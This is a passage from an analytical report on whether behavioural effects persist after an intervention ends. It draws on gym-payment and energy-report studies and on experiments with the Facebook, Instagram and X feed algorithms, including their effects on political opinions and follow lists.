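In both places, the eight-visit group gained about two-thirds of a visit a week more than the control group. The gain did not clearly fade over the 7 weeks of follow-up in Chicago or the 13 in San Diego. Weekly attendance in the San Diego group fell by 0.01 visits each week, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Even if that decline were real, Charness and Gneezy calculate that the gain would take 120 weeks to disappear.

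Students who had to make only one visit did not increase their attendance significantly more than the control group, so the lasting effect seems to come from repeated visits rather than from getting past the hassle of the first one. All of the gain came from students who had previously gone less than once a week. Those who already went regularly did not go more often afterward, and in San Diego they may have gone slightly less, possibly because being paid for something you already enjoy can make it feel like a job.

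Both follow-ups ended with the academic year, so neither measured whether the new habit lasted through a summer away from campus. That would have been a good test of how much the habit depended on cues.

Larger trials have been less encouraging. Quartz's *the surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes one with 836 people who had just joined a gym. Some could earn a $30 or $60 gift card by going nine times in six weeks, while a control group received $30 regardless. People expected to go three times a week, but they averaged two visits in the first week and one a week after eight weeks. The paid growent slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence about how habits fade, because the payments hardly changed how often people went and so gave them little extra practice to form a habit.

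At a large company, paying workers to use the workplace gym had modest long-run effects at best. The exception was workers who could also sign a commitment contract, which penalized them for not keeping up their exercise. They were still exercising more a year after the payments ended. Simple reminders seem to do less. *Digital Nudges Among New Gym Members* (2026) reports that WhatsApp messages did not increase new members' weekly visits.

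### After the energy reports stop

The longest follow-ups are of household electricity use. The company Opower mailed households regular reports that compared their energy use with that of similar neighbors and gave tips for saving. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) studied three of these programs, which covered 234,000 households in total. Households were randomly assigned to receive reports or not, and after about two years, some of the recipients were randomly chosen to stop receiving them. This made it possible to compare households that had never received reports, those that still received them, and those that no longer did.

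In the second year, the reports reduced electricity use by about 3 percent. After the reports stopped, the savings shrank by only 10 to 20 percent a year. If the decline stayed linear, the savings would disappear in five to ten years. But over the rest of the study, households that kept receiving reports saved 50 to 60 percent more than households that no longer did.

Households cut their energy use within days of opening each of the first few reports, then began to slip back. For households on a quarterly schedule, the savings from each early report would have disappeared in just over three months if another had not arrived. Savings faded four to eight times faster between these early reports than after two years of reports.

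Two years of reports therefore made the savings both larger and longer-lasting. If feeds work similarly, short experiments will overestimate how fast effects fade in long-time users.

Allcott and Rogers suggest that each early report reminded people to turn off the lights, but that their motivation faded after a week or two. They think repeated reports gradually produced more lasting changes, which may have been habits, such as turning off lights, or purchases, such as a more efficient air conditioner. At one site, 48 in every 1,000 households that received reports took part in the utility's programs for efficient appliances and home improvements, compared with 44 among households that didn't. That difference explains less than 2 percent of the savings, but the program records would miss many small purchases, such as light bulbs, because very few people claim rebates for them.

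*Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of residents' behavior from the effect of equipment in their homes. When a resident moved out, Opower stopped sending reports to that home, but the utility kept reading the meter. The next resident had never received a report there, so if the home still used less electricity than comparable homes in the control group, the cause was probably equipment the first resident had left behind.

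The study covered almost 140,000 such homes across 38 experiments. Before the move, the reports reduced electricity use by 2.1 percent. After it, use was still 1.1 percent lower, so 52 percent of the saving remained, though the margin of error is wide, from about a quarter to three-quarters. Two other results fit the explanation that equipment left in the home accounts for the lasting saving. In rented homes, where tenants have less reason and less freedom to install anything, no detectable saving remained after the move. In homes with electric heating, where draft-proofing a door saves electricity, much more of the saving remained.

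The method fails if thriftier people tended to move into the homes that had received reports. That seems unlikely, since buyers rarely see a home's electricity bills and would have no reason to know about the mailings.

Brandon and colleagues attribute the other 48 percent to habit, which probably overstates the role of habit. The first residents were still receiving reports until they moved, so the 48 percent includes both habits that would have survived without the reports and anything residents did only because the reports kept coming.

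Equipment may also explain why the results differ so much between fields. According to Brandon and colleagues, comparisons with other people can raise charitable giving, saving, tax compliance and voter turnout, but these gains do not persist after the comparisons stop, whereas reductions in water use do. A household can buy a more efficient showerhead, which keeps saving water afterward, but no similar purchase sustains voter turnout.

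### From payments and reports to feeds

If the habits created by the invented feed, which raised people's use from 40 to 60 minutes a day, followed the phone experiment's values for ρ and λ, about half of the extra 20 minutes would be the feed's direct effect and the rest would come from habit. After the company restored the old feed, use would quickly fall to about 50 minutes. The remaining excess over the original 40 minutes would average 10 minutes a day in the first three weeks, 6 in the next three and 4 in the three after that, and would drop below one minute in the fifth month.

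This calculation is rough. It assumes that habits fade at the same rate whether use is falling or going back up, and that years of exposure to a feed have the same kind of lasting effect as three weeks of payments. The energy results suggest that the second assumption makes the calculation overstate how fast habits fade.

A more basic difference between these studies and a feed is that the payments and energy reports left the thing people habitually used unchanged. The payments made it more expensive to use the phone, and the reports gave people a reason to save energy. In the phone experiment, the same icons, notifications and autoplaying videos were there before, during and after the payments. A company that runs a feed controls many of those cues, and can change them along with its ranking policy or leave them alone.

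If a company changes only the ranking of an app's feed, notifications would still prompt people to open the app, so they might open it as often as before but leave sooner. If the company also stopped the notifications, the cue account suggests that people would open the app less almost at once, and that much of the habit could return if the notifications did. The stock model can't distinguish these cases because it includes only minutes of use. None of the experiments on phones, gyms or electricity varied a feed's cues, so they don't show which change would work better. To find out, researchers would need to vary the ranking and notifications separately and record both how often people open the app and how long they stay.

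Unlike a gym, an app tuned to maximize use might send more notifications to someone who is drifting away. Participants in the phone experiment returned to several such apps when the payments ended, so the apps may have caused some of the rebound attributed to habit in the model. If so, the five-week half-life reflects both people's habits and the apps' responses to them.

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues propose that policymakers consider restricting design features that amplify self-control problems. They also say that addictive features are hard to distinguish from ones people simply find engaging, and that researchers need access to platforms' data to tell them apart.

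With that access, researchers could adapt the comparison of homes before and after a move. On a social media platform, the closest thing to the light bulbs and draft-proofing is what builds up in a user's account. Giving the account to a new person wouldn't be useful, but the company could keep the person and replace the account's contents. After restoring an old ranking policy, it would return a random group of consenting users to the follow list, settings and profile they had before the policy changed. Any after-effect that disappeared in that group would have been stored in the account, and any that remained would reflect a change in the users themselves.

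## Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In the fall of 2020, the collaboration between academics and Meta that paid people to deactivate their accounts also ran experiments on people who kept using theirs. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23 and left a control group on the usual algorithmic one. In a podcast interview, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Andrew Guess explained that the team chose a chronological feed because it follows a rule everyone understands and because Facebook had used one before it began ranking posts by engagement. Campaigners had also begun proposing such feeds as a policy while the team was planning the study.

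Meta recruited people by placing invitations at the top of their feeds. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), volunteers agreed to answer five surveys, share their activity on the platform and let the researchers track their internet use elsewhere. Meta invited 14.6 million users to one of the companion experiments on Facebook, and 1.3 percent consented. Those who consented were heavy users, so the researchers weighted the main survey results to represent Facebook and Instagram users more generally.

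### What the chronological feed changed

According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the control group spent 73 percent more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user in the US, while the chronological group spent 37 percent more. The chronological feed therefore reduced use by about 21 percent (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer's primer reports increases of 36 percent for TikTok and 20 percent for YouTube.

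The social scientist Dean Eckles had guessed that time on Facebook would fall by 8 percent, based partly on a leaked report on an earlier Facebook experiment. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, Eckles suggests that the effect grew over the three months through a feedback loop. People who enjoy the feed less log in and post less often, so they get fewer likes and comments from other people, which gives them less reason to log in. If that is right, part of the reduction came from this loop and might have taken a while to reverse after the old feed returned.

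What people saw also changed, though not all in the direction that critics of algorithms might expect:

| Type of content | Facebook: average share of feed | Facebook: change under chronological feed | Instagram: average share of feed | Instagram: change under chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
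| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6 percent in the algorithmic feed to roughly 4.4 percent in the chronological feed. A source counted as untrustworthy if Meta's fact-checking program had flagged it at least twice. Facebook's algorithm apparently reduced how much people saw from some unreliable sources while also showing them more insults.

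People on the chronological feed saw less from sources that shared their politics (48.1 percent of the feed, compared with 53.7 percent) and slightly less from sources on the other side (18.7 percent, compared with 20.7 percent). They saw more from moderate and mixed sources.

Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, argue that the result depends heavily on which posts a chronological feed includes. (Ravi Iyer, who used to work on Facebook's ranking, is not the Iyer who wrote the primer.) Facebook's version included every post from every page and group alongside posts from friends, and it did not penalize accounts that post constantly. A feed of only friends' original posts would probably look very different.

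Participants kept the friends, pages and groups they had added during years of algorithmic ranking, so the experiment did not return them to the Facebook of the 2000s.

### What stayed the same

Guess and colleagues had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge and political participation, including voting. People on the chronological feed did become less likely to like political posts or mention candidates on Facebook (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*). But the team found no significant effect on either kind of polarization or on political knowledge, and no detectable difference in turnout between the groups.

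A nonsignificant result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, a former Facebook and Twitter economist, estimates that the effect on affective polarization was less than 0.03 SD in this experiment and its two companions. The experiments could have missed smaller effects. Eckles had predicted effects of 0.02 SD or less on every survey outcome, and expected them to be hard to distinguish from zero in these experiments.

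The one partial exception was knowledge of recent news. Facebook's chronological feed reduced it by 0.035 SD (95 percent confidence interval −0.061 to −0.008) in the unweighted sample of volunteers. Weighting the sample to resemble all users makes the estimates less precise, and the reduction is then not significant. A small loss of knowledge would fit with people spending a fifth less time on a platform where they had been coming across news.

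### Removing reshares and like-minded sources

Two companion experiments on Facebook kept the algorithm but changed what reached the feed. In one, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent, and people spent about 5 percent less time on Facebook. Polarization did not fall. For affective polarization, the unweighted confidence interval reported by Eckles runs from −0.005 to +0.030 SD, which is consistent with a slight increase or a negligible reduction.

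News knowledge fell among the volunteers. Guess told Grossmann that most political news on Facebook arrived through reshares, and that reshared posts came from reliable sources more often than from unreliable ones. Removing reshares therefore removed more reliable information than unreliable.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the other experiment, which targeted echo chambers. For half of the 23,377 users, the experiment lowered the ranking of everything posted by friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. On a typical day, the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while the treated group saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. Most of the replacement posts came from politically neutral or mixed sources.

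None of eight measures of political attitudes changed significantly. Effects larger than 0.12 SD can be confidently ruled out for all eight, and the study was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. People's preference for their own side did not weaken either. When people in the treated group saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than people in the control group to react to it, comment on it or share it. Time on Facebook did not change significantly, so people leaving the platform cannot explain the lack of effect on attitudes.

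A newer experiment from the collaboration, published in July 2026, removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users. Over three months, those users' exposure to such sources fell by about 70 percent, again with no measurable effect on beliefs or polarization. But the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

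### Meta's emergency measures

All these experiments compared an altered feed with Facebook's normal one, but the normal feed changed around the election. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not mention these changes in their paper. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that readers may therefore have attributed the effects of an emergency version to Facebook's everyday algorithm.

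Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how often people saw links to news sites, and sorted the sites by independent ratings of their reliability. Untrustworthy sites' share of views fell by around 24 percent in the period from election day, November 3, to March 8, 2021. That period covers a little more than half of the chronological-feed experiment.

As a rough estimate, if the emergency measures cut the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24 percent for the whole three months and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 3.4 percent untrustworthy content without them, instead of 2.6 percent. The chronological feed's share, at 4.4 percent, would still have been larger, but by 28 percent instead of 69 percent.

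So the emergency measures could account for much of the difference, but probably not all of it. This calculation overstates the critics' case because the measures were in place for only part of the experiment. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge of false election stories may have hidden some of the measures' effect. They also defined untrustworthy content differently from the original study.

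Guess and colleagues replied with their own letter. They had already acknowledged in their original paper that the results might have been different if they had compared the existing algorithm with a different ranking system. That caveat only partly addresses the criticism, because Bagchi and colleagues objected that the existing algorithm changed during the experiment. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the collaboration's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

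The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects how to interpret the results on attitudes. From November on, the control group had a partly corrected feed, so both groups' feeds differed from the one they were used to. The results might therefore understate the effect of replacing Facebook's everyday algorithm.

The emergency measures were also a correction that Meta applied to everyone and later withdrew. In Bagchi and colleagues' data, the improvement in what people saw lasted about four months. The effect of ending the measures is hard to separate from the effect of the election dispute ending, but there is no sign in these data that four months of better ranking permanently changed what reached people's feeds.

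### Friends who kept the old feed

People with a chronological feed still had friends with algorithmic ones. Those friends decided what to share after seeing posts the algorithm had selected, so the algorithm still indirectly affected what the chronological group saw. This is one of the study's stated limitations.

Changing only some people's feeds could make an effect look more persistent than it is. Suppose people's hostility toward the other party comes partly from Facebook's ranking and partly from friends who have absorbed the same hostility. If one person's feed changes, their friends may keep that person's hostility alive. If everyone's feed changes, each person's hostility might fade, which could reduce their friends' hostility too. David Garcia, a professor at the University of Konstanz, made a related objection to reporters covering the studies, saying that the experiments worked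 on individuals, while polarization is "a collective phenomenon".

Politicians and publishers also had no reason to change their style for a few thousand volunteers. The experiment therefore missed what *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* calls "general equilibrium" effects, which appear only once everyone has adjusted to the new rule. If everyone had a chronological feed, the easiest way to get attention would be to post more often, which might fill feeds with even more junk than the experiment found. But outrageous posts would no longer get extra reach, so publishers might write fewer of them. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger, so even its figures on exposure may not apply if the feed changed for a whole country.

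### What the missing effects mean for persistence

Almost everyone in these experiments had already used Facebook or Instagram with an algorithmic feed, often for years, so the researchers measured the effect of switching the algorithm off. This reduced the time people spent on Facebook by a fifth, a large effect that habit did not prevent. The algorithm may originally have increased their use by more than a fifth, if some of the increase persisted as habit.

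The results on attitudes are strong evidence against an effect that is both large and quick to fade. If Facebook's ranking had been keeping people much more polarized than they would otherwise be, and if that polarization needed constant renewal, the chronological group should have been noticeably less polarized by December. It is possible that less incivility reduced polarization while more political content increased it, so that the two canceled out, but the companion experiments changed feeds in other ways and also found no effect on attitudes. The results can't distinguish a large effect that lasts for years from no effect at all, because neither would produce a change in three months.

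Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the project, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that a two-year study might have given a different answer from the three-month one. Guess noted that some participants had been on these platforms for more than a decade.

Whether tiny effects could add up to something important depends on how fast they fade. Cunningham compares the limit of 0.03 SD with the 1.1 SD growth in US affective polarization over 40 years. If an algorithmic feed added 0.03 SD every six weeks (Cunningham's figure for how long the altered feeds had been running) and none of it faded, the total would reach 1.1 SD in a little over four years. If each addition lost half its size every five weeks, as the effect on phone use seemed to, the total would never get much above 0.05 SD. A short experiment could produce the same result in either case.

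The 0.03 SD figure is only an upper limit, and the true effect may well be zero. Cunningham thinks the experiments are consistent with social media having caused all of the growth in polarization, but doubts that it caused most of it, because polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed and has not risen similarly in other countries. Nyhan and colleagues add that information often has small and temporary effects on opinions, which would make the lower total more likely.

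Some evidence suggests that a feed can briefly change people's feelings without these surveys detecting it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological timeline. Those users answered about individual posts they had just read, while Guess and colleagues asked about parties in general, at times unconnected with any particular post. Iyer and Schroeder recommend asking both kinds of question, since short product changes rarely affect general attitudes.

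Nyhan and colleagues also checked whether the effect of their experiment depended on how long people had been on Facebook. If years of exposure had fixed people's attitudes, recent joiners might have responded more to the altered feed, but they did not. This is only weak evidence against a lasting effect from earlier exposure, because recent joiners had also used the algorithmic feed, and a few months of it may be enough to produce its full effect.

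### No published follow-up after the old feed returned

The surveys ended too early to compare the two groups after everyone returned to the ordinary feed, so they could not measure an after-effect. Nyhan and colleagues report two surveys before September 24, one in October, one from November 4 to 18, and one from December 9 to 23, the day the experiment ended. They state that they measured every survey outcome while the altered feed was still running. Guess and colleagues' results, for both platform use and attitudes, likewise cover the three-month study period.

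A later survey of attitudes would probably have added little, since there was no detectable change that could have persisted. A later measurement of use would have been more valuable. Repeating the comparison that Allcott and colleagues made after the 2020 deactivation would show what happens to use after people have spent three months with a less absorbing feed instead of no feed. If the after-effect had been proportionally as large as in the phone experiment, about a third of the 21 percent reduction would have remained in the first three weeks.

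Eckles mentions that some of the project's data collection continued into 2021, so the records needed to test whether the effects persisted may exist. Surveying the same people again is probably not possible, because the researchers cut the link between survey answers and people's identities in February 2023.

Even a good follow-up would leave out people who had never used an algorithmic feed. To limit the risk of harm, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they acknowledge that an increase might raise polarization more than a reduction lowers it. They call for longer experiments and experiments on new users. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues found people on X who were still using a chronological feed. Turning the algorithm on for them shifted their political opinions, but turning it off for others had no comparable effect.

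## Switching X's feed algorithm on and off in 2023

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The algorithmic feed was the default, but a minority of users had chosen the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues ran their switch-on and switch-off experiments without help from X. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed the study. At the start, 76 percent were using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either feed for about seven weeks between July and September, and paid $2.50 to those who used the assigned feed and completed a second survey. About half of each group was therefore assigned to switch feeds.

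In the second survey, 85 percent of respondents said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. A smaller number installed a browser extension that recorded which feed they were on, and 89 percent of them were on their assigned feed.

### The effects in each direction

The table shows the main results. Each number compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and kept it.

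| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | −7.4 points | +0.8 points |
| Index of all the policy and news questions (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
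| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |

All the switch-on effects are statistically significant except the one on partisanship and affective polarization, and none of the switch-off effects are statistically significant. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime.

The margins of error on the individual questions are wide. The effect on views of the Trump investigations, for example, could be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

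Switching the algorithm on and switching it off had asymmetric effects on political opinions, whatever the cause. If switching it off had undone what switching it on added, the index would have fallen by 0.12 SD. The published estimate and its p-value imply a margin of error from about −0.03 to +0.06 SD for the switch-off effect, which rules out a fall of that size. The switch-off experiment was three times as large as the switch-on experiment, and so more precise. This comparison is needed because one significant result and one nonsignificant result do not by themselves prove that two effects differ.

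The evidence for persistence is weaker for engagement, which combines several measures of how people use X. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by somewhere between 0.03 and 0.25 SD, and switching it off changed engagement by between −0.12 and +0.01 SD. Both results are consistent with a rise of about 0.08 SD when the algorithm is switched on and an equal fall when it is switched off, so the experiment does not show that the extra use of X continues afterward.

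### Followed accounts as a store of past influence

Gauthier and colleagues think part of the explanation is which accounts each person follows. They have some evidence for each of the three steps in their argument.

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts that each participant would see on the chronological and algorithmic feeds, and a language model, Llama 3, classified them. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed, an increase of about 20 percent, while the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher, an increase of 3 percent. Posts from political activists rose by 5.9 points. Posts from news organizations fell the most, from about 27 percent of the chronological feed to 11 percent of the algorithmic one.

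People then follow some of the accounts they are shown. After seven weeks, 11.7 percent of those switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Conservative activists made up the whole increase in activist accounts followed.

In the last step, the new accounts keep supplying posts after a person moves to the chronological feed.

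The researchers tested this last step by looking at every participant's chronological feed at the end of the experiment, even if the participant was then using the algorithmic one. In the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60 percent) higher, and the share from conservative activists was 6.1 points (28 percent) higher. The feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

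This difference is the experiment's best evidence of persistence, though it is an after-effect on what people would see rather than on what they think. Anyone who had switched the algorithm off that day would have returned to a more conservative chronological feed than the one they had before switching it on.

Some of the evidence comes from small samples. The researchers could see whom a participant followed in only 2,387 cases, and only 556 of those participants had started on the chronological feed. A difference of 3.7 points in a group of that size is about ten people. Only 599 participants supplied feeds at the end, and if 24 percent of them had started on the chronological feed, the 9.0-point estimate depends on roughly 145 people. Its margin of error puts it between 2.6 and 15.5 points.

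The algorithm also promoted liberal activists by 3.1 points, about as much as conservative ones, yet people did not follow more liberal accounts. Exposure alone therefore does not lead people to follow accounts. Something about the conservative activists, or about the people who saw them, made the difference, but it remains unexplained.

The researchers collected each person's list of followed accounts only once, after the second survey, so they did not directly observe anyone keeping or dropping an account. They infer that people kept them because those who switched the algorithm off ended up following much the same mix of accounts as those who left it on. This is reasonable indirect evidence, because if people had started dropping conservative activists after switching the algorithm off, the two groups should have differed after seven weeks, and they did not.

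People who switched the algorithm off still followed the same accounts, but they saw considerably more posts from news organizations, both liberal and conservative, and fewer from liberal activists. Their opinions did not change. The accounts they followed may therefore explain why they kept seeing conservative posts, but not why the return of news posts had no effect.

### From asymmetry to persistence

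The researchers conclude that initial exposure to the algorithm has "persistent effects on users' current political attitudes". The averages for all four groups show why that is tempting:

| Outcome | Chronological feed throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic feed throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
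| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Three of the four groups are close together, and the group that differs is the only one that did not use the algorithm that summer. The invented feed that raised people's use from 40 to 60 minutes a day would produce the same pattern if its whole effect remained after people stopped using it. On this reading, seven weeks of the algorithm made people more conservative, years of it had already done the same to those who used it before the study, and seven weeks without it did not reverse the shift.

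That reading requires treating the people in the last two columns as if they were the people in the first two at a later stage, but the experiment followed no one through both stages. The researchers surveyed the people for whom they had switched the algorithm on while those people were still using it, and then the study ended. The people for whom they switched it off had been using it for an unknown length of time, and nobody had measured their opinions before they started using it.

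Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, but many descriptions of the study overlook this. Nature Asia's press release *Social sciences* (2026) says the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed", and the media researcher Timothy Graham writes that the new following patterns endured after people switched back. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) also presents the followed accounts as the explanation of the asymmetry, whereas the paper says only that they help explain it.

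The main rival explanation is that the two groups of users were different to begin with. X put everyone on the algorithmic feed by default, so users had to make some effort to get the chronological one. Those who had done so were more likely to have a college education (63 percent, compared with 56 percent), more likely to use X for hard news (73 percent, compared with 68 percent) and slightly older. They may pay closer attention to political posts and react more when the supply of those posts changes. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed may have scrolled past the activists' posts all along. If so, the algorithm never changed their opinions, and switching it off had no effect to reverse.

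Gauthier and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they reweighted the chronological users to match the algorithmic users on measured characteristics, and then did the reverse. The asymmetry remained both times. Second, they used those characteristics to predict which feed each person would have chosen. If the kind of person mattered, algorithmic users who resembled chronological users should have responded like them, but the researchers found no significant evidence of this.

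These checks make it unlikely that age, education or news habits produced the asymmetry. The researchers acknowledge that the checks don't cover unmeasured traits. They give the example of a desire for control, which could lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to the same posts. The measured differences between the groups are small, so they probably predict people's choice of feed rather poorly, and unmeasured traits could explain much of that choice.

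Many of the chronological users had probably used the algorithm too, because it was the default feed before they changed the setting. If its effects were permanent, these people would still have had them when the experiment began, and switching the algorithm on again should have added little. It did add something, perhaps because their earlier exposure had been brief, because its effects had worn off, or because the algorithm had changed after Elon Musk bought the platform less than a year before the experiment. If the effects had worn off, that would count against lasting persistence, but the experiment can't show whether this happened.

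On balance, the experiment shows that the algorithm can change opinions and follow lists within weeks, and that switching it off does not quickly change the opinions of people who already use it. Persistence is probably the simplest explanation of the two results together, especially since changes to follow lists also changed people's chronological feeds. But this is an inference, and nobody has directly measured whether the changes in opinion persist.

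It may also explain the null results from Facebook in 2020, where people kept their old connections. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that paying people to leave Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization, while changing the feed did not, because leaving cuts people off from the accounts as well as the ranking. The 2020 deactivation fits this explanation less well, since it cut people off just as completely but had no significant effect on either kind of polarization.

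### Reactions from other researchers

Other researchers have mostly praised the method and questioned how far the results reach. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the communication researcher Judith Möller calls the experiment very carefully conducted and the effects small. Möller notes that media of all kinds tend to influence which issues people find important and are less likely to change stable attitudes such as party identification. The experiment's lack of any effect on partisanship fits this pattern. An opinion that shifts over seven weeks because its subject is heavily covered in the news may shift back when the coverage changes.

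Möller also points out that 22.7 percent of the people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9 percent of the others. If those who left were the ones who disliked the posts they saw, the results could overstate how persuasive the algorithm was. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated their results under extreme assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropout did not explain them.

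In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the four researchers, accepts that the effects are small by the usual conventions but notes that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. This implies that the effects could build up, but the group averages give little support to that. People who had been on the algorithmic feed all along were no more conservative on these questions, taken together, than people who had been on it for seven weeks. The comparison is loose because the two groups chose different feeds to begin with, but it fits an effect that levels off early better than one that keeps growing.

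Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collects four more reactions. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, repeats the caveat about unmeasured traits. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist, says it is unknown whether the effect lasts, grows or fades over the long term. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, and that the most engaging political posts in this period happened to be conservative.

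If Quattrociocchi is right, the political direction of the effect depends on when a person used the algorithm. Someone who used it in the summer of 2023 would have a follow list shaped by the most engaging accounts of that summer, and someone who used it in another year might have a different list. If the company later adjusted its ranking, that would correct future recommendations but leave both follow lists unchanged.

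### Later studies of X's algorithm

Two studies published in 2026 examine what X's algorithm shows people, though neither measures whether it changes their opinions.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), a language model operated 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 presidential election. Each account had one of 14 invented personas, with an age, a hometown and a political outlook. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account spent four sessions a day on each feed. The algorithmic feed contained more right-leaning, toxic and polarizing posts than the chronological one, but not significantly more left-leaning posts. The imbalance that Gauthier and colleagues found in 2023 was therefore still present a year later, in accounts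 with no history on the platform.

The personas' opinions were fixed in advance, so the study could not test persuasion. Morosini and colleagues warn that activity on one feed may affect the other, which would make the two look more alike than they are. For example, an account that follows an activist it found through the algorithm will also see that activist's posts in its chronological feed, just as the human participants did.

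The other study followed 715 American users. Its main finding, as Petrova (2026) describes it in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, was that the algorithm favored posts that conflicted with users' values, especially among left-leaning users. The likely reason is that people reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm treats a reply as a sign of interest.

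This suggests the algorithm can influence what people see in a second way, which has different consequences when it is switched off. People probably don't follow many of the accounts they argue with. A post that reached someone only because it made them angry would therefore disappear from a chronological feed at once, while posts from an activist they had come to like would stay. That might help explain why Democrats in the 2023 experiment saw more conservative posts under the algorithm without becoming more conservative. It also means the algorithm's influence could be easy to reverse for some users and hard for others. X may keep a record of the replies, which could shape the algorithmic feed if the person goes back to it.

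X has changed its system since these studies collected their data. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), which relays an American report, X's former head of product Nikita Bier said that the company had cut anger-provoking content tenfold. This is a secondhand report of a company's claim about its own product. X has also published the code of its algorithmic feed, but Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* explains that AI now does most of the selecting and that the data behind it are unclear, so the code reveals little about what people will see. These changes are less of a drawback for studying persistence, because the question is which effects remain after the company has replaced the system.

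### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Researchers would recruit users of the chronological feed and record their opinions and the accounts they follow. They would move a random half to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, then move them back and survey both groups again after perhaps one, four and twelve weeks. Because the groups would be assigned at random, differences in personality could not explain a gap between them.

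A simpler version of the account reset suggested earlier would restore only the follow list. When the algorithm is switched off, a second random draw would select half of the people in each group to get back the list they had at the start. The reset has to include people who never left the chronological feed, because they too will have followed new accounts, and losing those might itself annoy them or change their opinions. The analysis would compare people who had used the algorithm with people who had not, separately among those whose lists were reset and those whose lists were left alone.

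| Where the effect on opinions is stored | Gap if people keep their follow lists | Gap if researchers reset the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: it needs the algorithm running | Closes quickly | Closes quickly |
| In the follow list | Lasts | Closes |
| In people's minds | Lasts | Lasts |

A mixture is also possible, in which case the reset would close part of the gap. Opinions might take a few weeks to change after the feed does, so the later surveys matter most.

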